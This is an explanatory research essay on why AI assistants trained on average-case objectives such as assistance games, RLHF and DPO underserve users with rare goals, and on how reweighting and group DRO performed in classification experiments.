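# Making AI assistants serve rare human goals as well as common ones

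## What an assistant learns, and what makes a goal rare

To act for a person, an AI assistant has to infer their goal from what they do, such as typing a request, moving a mouse or laying the first row of bricks. Developers train assistants on the behaviour or judgments of many people. The usual training objective is an average over all of them, so each goal counts in proportion to how often it appears. An assistant can therefore fail at a goal that seldom appears in its training data and still score well, and nobody looking only at the overall score would notice.

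Researchers have defined the assistant's task in two main ways. One is as a game between the person and the assistant. The other, common for chatbots, is to train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rare goals are represented differently in the two because only the game includes the person's goal as a variable.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows which goal defines it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a clean definition on the way to training a building assistant for the video game Minecraft. The game consists of

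- a set of states $S$ of the world, with a rule for how the state changes when the two players act;
- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ from which chance draws the starting state and the goal $\theta$;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

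The person sees $\theta$ and acts on a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The assistant never sees it. Its policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ depends only on the history $h_t$, meaning the states so far and what each player did in them. The score of the pair is their expected total reward:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $R$ at step $t$ and the game lasts $T$ steps.

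A goal can be anything that defines success. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of tests that the finished program should pass. In their Minecraft game, the goal is a complete house, specified block by block, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

The expectation in $J$ is over the distribution of goals, $p(\theta)$, so a goal gets a thousandth of the weight in training if one user in a thousand has it. This distribution is also the assistant's starting belief about what the person wants. After watching the person act, the assistant should assign each goal a probability proportional to $p(\theta)$ times the probability that someone with that goal would have acted that way. A goal with a small $p(\theta)$ therefore needs stronger evidence to become the most probable.

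The idea comes from two papers. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a "hidden-goal" decision problem, in which a user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and the assistant observes everything except that goal. The model treats the user as part of the environment, behaving in a fixed way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the user a second player, who has a reason to teach because giving up a little reward now can show the assistant what to do later. The paper assumes that both players know the distribution over goals, and proves that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the assistant's belief about the user's goal, $\theta$. Under such a pair, how much the assistant helps with a rare goal in a given state depends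 only on that belief.

In one of their toy problems, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people care only about staples and 5% only about paperclips. A robot with no other evidence does best on average by making 90 staples, for a mean of 85.5 useful items against 50 from the mixed batch, but people who want paperclips get nothing useful. If the person first makes two paperclips, a robot that can interpret that choice makes 90 paperclips, and having a rare goal is then no disadvantage. The prior harms people with rare goals when their actions leave the goal in doubt, or when training never taught the assistant to interpret those actions.

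### Learning from comparisons

For language models the dominant approach has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its steps. People see a prompt $x$ with two responses and mark the one they prefer, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model then assumes that some reward $r^*$ lies behind these choices, and that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the difference in rewards:

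$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)\big)$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The response with the higher reward is chosen about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Since nobody can observe $r^*$, developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons.

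They then train the assistant's policy $\pi$ to produce responses with a high $r_\phi$, minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far can get high scores for bad responses. The penalty helps prevent this and keeps the responses varied.

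Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the penalized objective has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turning that around expresses the reward of a response $y$ through the policy: it is $u(y) = \beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken at $y$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

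$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\big]$$

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference alignment. But the objective matches two-stage RLHF only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines.

Two features of these formulas matter for rare goals. First, the reward takes only a prompt and a response, so it includes neither $\theta$ nor who made the comparison. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's group, $g$, by writing the reward as $r(x, y, g)$, which requires somebody to have recorded the group. Second, the formulas pull the assistant toward the reference policy. If the response that suits an unusual user is a thousand times less likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than the standard response,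 its reward must be higher by $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, for the two to become equally likely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF discourages a model from hedging or asking what the user meant, because annotators usually rate single responses. This should do the most harm when the most likely reading of a request is wrong.

### Regret and worst-group performance

Raw reward is a poor way to compare how well an assistant serves different goals. A castle offers more blocks to place than a shed, so the castle builder collects more reward even from a mediocre assistant. Regret corrects for this. It is the gap between the best achievable return in a situation and the return obtained. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it for a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$ as

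$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return.

How close an assistant can come to the "best achievable" result depends on how that result is defined. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with an oracle that knows the goal. No real assistant can always match this oracle, and they construct a case with $|G|$ equally likely goals in which every assistant makes at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 |G|$ mistakes per episode on average. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, 2026) use a fairer benchmark for a repeated game in which the goal may change every round. They compare against the best pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant, where that assistant also sees only what the person does. Their efficient algorithms approach $1 - 1/e$ of the best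 pair's total reward, about 63%, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Worst-group accuracy is a measure from classification research. Evaluators divide the data into groups, score each one separately and report the lowest score. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with most of the waterbirds pictured against water. Of 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average was high partly because evaluators conventionally weight each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training data, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical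 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains. A group with few training examples therefore has little effect on the average.

### Three ways for a goal to be rare

A rare goal, in what follows, is one with a small share of the training data. That can come about in quite different ways.

An ordinary user can have an unusual goal. A programmer who usually wants bugs removed might ask for a program with a bug in it because she is teaching a class. Knowing who she is doesn't help the assistant recognize this goal, and her past requests would mislead it. The assistant has to infer the goal from the request itself or ask her.

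A user can also belong to a small group. A blind man wants answers without tables, because his screen reader goes through them cell by cell. He wants this every time, so memory or a recorded preference would fix most of the problem, and a group label would help predict what he wants.

Other goals are common in the world but scarce in the training data. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, and many of them farm, but a company that collects its comparisons from English-speaking contractors will get few questions in Hausa about maize. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this mismatch for situations in a simulated environment rather than for users. In their version, a class of situations has share $\alpha$ in training and a larger share $\beta$ in deployment, and the dangerous case has $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one.

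The difference affects how a remedy must be justified. Giving the maize farmers more weight brings the training average closer to the average over the people served, so even someone who cares only about the mean should want it. The blind man and the programmer may be just as rare in the world as in the data. If so, giving them extra weight moves the training average away from the true average, and somebody has to decide that this is worth it.

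### Rare, badly served, hard, harmful

Assistants need not serve rare goals badly. Fern and colleagues show this for a restricted game in which the assistant offers help before each step, such as a shortcut to a folder, and the user accepts the offer if it suits their goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The assistant offers whatever suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with what it has seen. Each rejected offer rules out at least half of the remaining goals, weighted by how common they are, but never the true goal. A user with goal $\theta$ therefore rejects at most $-\log_2 p(\theta)$ offers, where $p(\theta)$ is the share of users who have that goal. That is at most one rejected offer for a goal that half of users have, nine for a goal that one in a thousand have, and nineteen for one in a million.

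So the assistant can make more mistakes when a goal is rarer, but the limit on mistakes rises slowly. When the prior is wrong, this bound still uses the share the assistant assumes. If half the world has a goal but the data put it at one in a thousand, the assistant can make nine mistakes instead of one. An assistant that treats all of 1,000 goals as equally likely makes at most nine mistakes on any of them, which improves the guarantee for the rarest goals and weakens it for the most common. The result relies on the generous assumptions that wrong offers carry no penalty, that the assistant knows which actions suit which goal, and that the true goal is on its list with a prior above zero, since there is no bound otherwise.

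Conversely, assistants can serve common needs badly. Programmers often write ambiguous requests, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that a plain autocomplete tool cannot ask which meaning they intended.

A goal's rarity is separate from its difficulty. Few users want every answer in capital letters, but they are easy to please. Wedding seating plans are a common request and a hard one. If no arrangement will satisfy both families, an assistant can do as well as anyone could and still leave the couple unhappy. Regret accounts for this kind of difficulty because it counts only the shortfall from what a better policy would have achieved, but it does not separate out goals that are hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues name both too little data and greater difficulty as causes of a group's poor results, and remedies aimed at group size can miss the difficulty. When Sagawa and colleagues weighted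 groups by the inverse of their frequency on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. They explain that some groups are easier to fit than others, and that the weights overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the rest.

Harmful goals can be common, like spam, and rare goals can be harmless, like the teacher's deliberate bug. Requests are harder to handle when the same words could serve both harmful and harmless goals. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer keeps people safe, but it could also help someone make a dangerous compound. Among the considerations Anthropic lists are how probable harm is, given the plausible reasons behind a request, and how severe it would be.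 A worst-group objective includes neither. If the few would-be poisoners formed a separate group, safety advice would serve them worst of all, and training would push the assistant toward helping them.

Reweighting and group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, have worked on data where every example has a correct answer and a known group. Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the group is known during training but not at test time. A simulated assistance game is close to this setting, because the designer draws $\theta$ and so knows it during training. But the assistant still has to infer the goal, and changing each goal's weight in training also changes the prior it uses to do so. Preference data are further from this setting, because often nobody recorded who made a comparison, and the reward needed to identify the worst group is itself an estimate. Do methods built for labelled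 classification data still help when the assistant cannot see the goal, or when the reward comes from a trained model?

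## How training on typical users neglects rare goals

Whether reweighting, group DRO or resampling helps depends on why the assistant fails people with rare goals, and there are at least four possible reasons. The assistant may reason correctly from a prior that gives the goal a low probability. Training may stop before the assistant has learned to serve the goal. The reward may come from pooled choices, which show what people prefer but not how much. The assistant may also rely on a wrong model of how people act and misread someone who cannot show what they want.

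### A small prior, used correctly

Suppose an assistant does everything right. It watches a person take a series of actions, each of them three times likelier under one rare goal than under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each action triples the odds of the rare goal. If a share $p$ of users have that goal, then after $n$ actions

$$\frac{P(\text{rare goal})}{P(\text{any other goal})} = 3^n \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

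If each action triples a goal's odds, a goal with a prior of 1% starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 243 to 99 after five actions, which makes it more likely than all the other goals combined. A goal with a prior of 0.01% starts at 1 to 9,999 and needs nine actions. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of actions, because tripling zero gives zero.

The assistant makes no error here. Suppose that people with the 1% goal take the telling action 90% of the time and everyone else takes it 30% of the time. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the rare goal. About 66 of them take the telling action four times in a row, as do about 80 of the other 9,900. These 146 people look identical to the assistant. If it must choose a goal now, serving the common goal satisfies 80 of them and serving the rare one satisfies 66. An assistant that maximizes the average therefore fails all 66, even though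 they took the telling action every time. It would serve the rare goal instead if success were worth 25% more to people with that goal and the reward included the difference.

Each tenfold drop in the prior requires only about two more actions, the same slow logarithmic growth that Fern and colleagues found for rejected offers. Whether two actions matter depends on how long the person and the assistant work together. Someone building a house acts hundreds of times, so a late start on the right goal does little harm, but someone who types a single question into a chatbot may never provide the fifth piece of evidence.

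### Training that stops short of the best average

In practice, training stops near the policy with the highest mean return without reaching it. Suppose the return for every goal runs from 0 to 1. An assistant that serves 99% of users perfectly and gives the other 1% nothing has a mean return of 0.99, so ignoring a goal held by 1% of users lowers the mean by at most 0.01. More generally, suppose the assistant could serve a goal held by a share $\alpha$ of users better without serving any other goal worse. If training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best mean, the return on that goal can still be up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ lower than it could have been. When $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 1%, this shortfall can be as large as 1, the full range of the return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for rare levels in simulated environments.

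An error this small is also hard to detect. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant in 1,000 simulated games, the pair of players completed an average of 79.8% of the house, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. Building nothing in one game out of every hundred would have lowered that average by about 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

Longer training may not fix this. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text, then checked how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of its data, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Its recall began to improve steadily only once their share passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter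 model, trained on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of its data, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so to lower its average loss it should use each unit of capacity on the data that reduces the loss most. When biographies are a small enough share of the data, that is always the web text. Above some threshold, using capacity on biographies reduces the loss more, and the model learns them quickly. The threshold is lower for larger models. The same jump appeared when the rare material was practice at calculating the slope of a line, so it isn't limited to memorizing facts.

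These thresholds are far above 1%, but the smaller model was trained on 320,000 biographies, which take a lot of capacity to store. A preference for short answers takes far less, so its threshold may be tiny. Gu and colleagues also didn't test anything like assistance. Still, it probably holds for assistants that neglecting rare material can be the best use of a model's limited capacity when training minimizes average loss, in which case more training on the same mixture changes little. They also found that randomly removing some biographies from the training set made models recall more in total, because each remaining one appeared more often. By analogy, training an assistant on a few examples each of a great many unusual goals might teach it none of them.

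### Choices pooled without their strength

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's preference but that nobody recorded, such as who the person is. Because the reward model doesn't have this context, it has to merge everyone's preferences into one score, a problem that more data and a larger model would not solve.

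They prove that it merges them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. The reward model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any function. It holds because, at the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss and ignoring a small penalty on large scores, each option's predicted win rate against the whole field equals its observed win rate, which the Borda count measures. The predicted win rate rises with the option's score, so scores and Borda counts must rank the options in the same order.

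Suppose 90% of users gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 10% gain 20 from B and nothing from A. The mean utility is 0.9 for A and 2.0 for B, but if everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 90% of the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.9$, so A scores higher than B by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If people instead choose with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, because A is worth only 1 more to them than B. A still scores higher, but only by about 0.65.

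Policy training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. Under the penalized objective, a reward gap of $\ln 9$ multiplies the odds of A over B by $9^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives A nine times as often as B, matching the split in votes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1, so the assistant almost never gives the minority's preferred answer.

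Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method of fitting comparisons can recover the mean utility in general. In the example, if the minority gained 2 from B instead of 20, the mean utility of B would be 0.2, and A would be the better response. But people who reliably pick what they prefer would make the same choices in both cases, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the data.

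The learned order does match mean utility when hidden context acts as independent and identically distributed noise across options. A minority's strong, consistent preference is not noise of this kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This makes its advice slightly better for most customers but much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

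Ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes reasonable. An option's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings, so the most anyone can do to raise it is rank the option first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A developer who wanted to use mean utility instead would need another way to measure how strongly people feel, and would have to trust that measure.

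The size of the damage depends on how much people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often each person's choices match the majority vote. In real judgments of Reddit post summaries, the five busiest annotators each matched it 81–87% of the time, and personalizing the reward model helped little. In a synthetic dataset with eight simulated users, one user matched the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled reward model failed to capture that user's preferences.

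*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a standard Bradley–Terry reward model predicted the choices of larger groups of simulated users. On one dataset, the model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices but only 56.7% of those made by the 15% of users with the least widely shared preferences. On another, where three minority types each made up 5% of users, it predicted 78.8% of the majority's choices and 31.5% of the minority's. Random guessing would get half right, so the model did worse than random guessing for minority users on the second dataset, because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people with opposite ones.

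Telling the model who the user is removes much of the hidden context. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading reward models pick the response that suits a particular user 70–75% of the time, while a judge given the user's criteria does so about 98–99% of the time. The general models do better than chance because most people share some criteria, such as clear structure. But an identity is less informative than a list of criteria, since the model must still learn what each user wants. Zhao and colleagues tested three personalized methods. The best of them narrowed the gap between majority and minority from 31 points to 19 on the first dataset and from 47 to 9 on the second. The other two did worse than the standard model for the minority on the first dataset. Since the users' identities were no longer hidden, the remaining gap looks more like the neglect that comes with average-case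 training. Zhao and colleagues likewise blame an objective in which common preferences supply a larger and more consistent share of the training signal.

### A wrong model of the person

An assistant can also fail someone whose goal is perfectly common. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the controls are hard to use and their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot has to work out what they want by comparing this attempt with the others they might have made, which make up their choice set $\Xi$. The usual model gives an attempt $\xi$ the probability

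$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{e^{k\, r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} e^{k\, r(\xi')}}$$

where $r$ is the person's reward and $k$ measures how reliably they choose the better option.

The robot's conclusion depends on which options it puts in $\Xi$. Suppose it assumes the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. It starts with equal belief in two goals, one that rewards the fraction kept in the cup and one that rewards the fraction spilled, and $k$ is 5. The person then spills 75%. Someone who wanted to keep the coffee in the cup would seldom spill that much if they had a free choice, so the robot concludes that the person is about 12 times as likely to want to spill the coffee as to keep it. If the robot knew that this person could only spill 75% or 100%, it would conclude from the same spill that they were about 3.5 times as likely to want to keep the coffee as to spill it.

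More evidence helps the person overcome a small prior, but it makes a robot with the wrong choice set more confident in the wrong goal. After three such attempts to teach it, that robot favours spilling by about 1,800 to 1.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person always makes the best attempt they can, a robot whose choice set overestimates their abilities can become certain of the wrong reward, while one whose choice set underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. They therefore prefer to underestimate, so their robot compares each demonstration only with others that would have been similar or easier to produce: slightly noisier ones, ones with fewer joystick inputs and ones with steadier inputs. From this comparison, the robot can infer that a person who spilled three quarters of the coffee was carefully trying to keep it in.

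They tried this with ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks using controls that prevented a perfect demonstration. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The cautious robot estimated the true reward more accurately and had lower regret. The students' difficulties came from the controls, not from age or disability, so the study shows that the mechanism works as described but not how well the method would serve the people it is meant for. The method also needs tuning for each environment.

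### Unusual houses in the largest assistance game

In the assistance games solved before 2025, the assistant chose among fewer than 20 goals. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, which makes it by far the largest test of whether an assistant can infer an unfamiliar goal. The two players build in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and they gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. The goals are houses that volunteers built when asked to make any house they liked, and the test houses are different from the training houses.

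A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, barely learned to help. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The successful method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to search ahead for good moves, much as a chess program does. In tests with a simulated person, it cut the blocks that the person had to place or break from 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the house itself.

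Sixteen people each built one randomly chosen test house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, often removing other wrong blocks after a person broke one or two.

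There are so many possible houses that practically every test house is rare, in that the assistant has never seen it. The assistant can still help because houses have walls, floors and roofs in common. The people at risk are those whose house lacks this usual structure, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not break down any result by how unusual the house was. The human study could not have shown much about this either, because if one house in a hundred were of some odd type, sixteen random draws would have only about a 15% chance of including one.

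Some details of the experiment suggest where trouble might arise. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, which is a bad sign for rare types. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to counter this. Without it, the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18%, though with wide margins of error. The simulated people learned to build from recordings of just five real people. The researchers also shrank houses up to twice the size limit to fit the grid, and apparently left out anything larger. A breakdown of the results by rarity would be easy to produce, since the network already outputs a probability for every block. The researchers could sort the test houses by the probability the network assigned them at the start and compare the actions saved.

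### Measurements on language-model assistants

The closest evidence on how widely used assistants handle rare goals comes from tests of instructions that go against a model's habits. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 leading models as coding agents on 256 rules spread over 60 tasks. Every model followed rules less well when the rules went against its defaults. Models giving hidden goals a low probability cannot easily explain this, because the instructions stated the rules outright. Incomplete training on unusual instructions could explain it, as could the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference policy. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) calls the tendency "cognitive inertia" and traces it to the conventions that training reinforces.

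Other studies vary the user and keep the task the same. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of many invented personas. About 7–20% of the personas got consistently poor results from at least six of ten models, and neither larger nor newer models avoided the problem. In tests with real people, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that retail agents succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models answered less accurately for users with less education or weaker English, and least accurately for users with both. However, the models it tested are long out of date.

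One likely cause of this neglect is who supplies the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that native English speakers from wealthy Western countries are over-represented at every stage, from scraping the web to collecting preferences. This is better evidence that assistants misread unusual ways of asking than that they neglect rare goals, since someone who asks a shop's chatbot for a refund in an unusual dialect has a very common goal. To show neglect, researchers would need to compare how well an assistant serves each goal with how often that goal appeared in its training data. The results of Zhao and colleagues come closest, but their users are simulated.

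## Reweighting and group DRO, and what they achieved in classification

A rare goal contributes little to the average-case training objective, so the obvious remedy is to increase its weight. Researchers developed the main methods for this on classification tasks, and the methods differ in how they choose which examples to weight more heavily.

### Fixed weights and moving weights

Suppose a training set has $n$ examples in $m$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$. Average-case training minimizes $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

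Inverse-frequency reweighting multiplies the loss of every example in group $g$ by $n/(m\,n_g)$. The group sizes cancel, so training minimizes the plain average of the group losses, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g L_g(\theta)$. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has 1,387 training pictures of blond men and 71,629 of non-blond women. Under reweighting, one picture of a blond man counts as much as about 52 pictures of non-blond women.

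Group-balanced sampling aims at the same average, but it makes rare examples come up more often instead of giving each one more weight. At each step, the training program picks a group at random, with every group equally likely, and then picks an example from that group. A cruder version, subsampling, randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one.

All of these correct only for size. Group DRO responds to how well the model is currently doing on each group, by minimizing the loss of the worst one:

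$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

On the right, $q$ is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Training alternates between two steps. One updates the weights,

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}}$$

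where $\eta$ is a step size, and the other adjusts the model to reduce the loss under the new weights.

For example, say two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. Multiplying the weights by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$ gives 0.61 and 1.23, and dividing by their sum gives 0.33 and 0.67. If the losses stayed the same, another update would raise the second group's weight to 0.80. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first update would raise it only to 0.52.

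This update does not use group size. If the group with the loss of 0.9 made up 90% of the data, group DRO would still shift weight toward it, while inverse-frequency reweighting would favour the small group, whose loss is already low.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Neural network losses are not convex, and for non-convex losses they construct an example with two data points in which every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0, although a compromise model would have a worst loss of 0.6. Their guarantee that the algorithm approaches the best worst-group loss also covers only convex losses, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Training with group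 DRO took less than 5% longer than average-case training for the same number of passes through the data.

### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on the waterbird photographs described earlier, on CelebA and on MultiNLI. The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from dark. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each dataset has a shortcut that works for most examples and fails for the smallest group. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" usually mark a contradiction, but in 1,521 training pairs the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

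The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy after tuning, in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. The researchers implemented reweighting as group-balanced sampling.

| Dataset | Training examples (smallest group) | Average-case training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 (56) | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 162,770 (1,387) | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
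| MultiNLI | 206,175 (1,521) | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5. On the two image tasks, reweighting achieved most of that gain.

These results depend on regularization, which means measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. When the researchers trained to convergence with the usual settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as average-case training. On MultiNLI it scored 66.4%, against 65.7% for average-case training. It helped substantially only on Waterbirds, where it scored 76.9% against 60.0%.

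The reason is that a large network can fit all of its training data. In these runs, every model classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in its worst group. Once the loss is near zero on every group, group DRO has little left to improve. The errors appear on new pictures, because a network can memorize the 1,387 blond men in the training data without learning to recognize blond hair on other men.

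Sagawa and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They used an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, or stopped training after a single pass through the images. With early stopping, group DRO scored 86.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.3% on that of CelebA, while average-case training scored 6.7% and 25.0%, much worse than when it ran to convergence. Regularization alone is bad for rare groups because a restricted model cannot fit everything, and average-case training uses its limited capacity on the common groups, much as Gu and colleagues found with rare biographies. Group DRO without regularization often doesn't help rare groups either.

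Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned, so smaller groups had more added to their loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

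### Why weights fade in large networks

Reweighting groups matters only when a model has to compromise between them. For example, suppose a model must give the same number to 100 people, of whom 90 want 0 and 10 want 1. It minimizes the average squared error by answering 0.1, or 0.5 if the two groups count equally. A model that can give each person a different number can give everyone the number they want under either weighting.

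Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this effect in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had largely gone after 1,000 passes through the data. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote of nine networks, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on a test picture. Networks with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights mattered no more than changing the seed.

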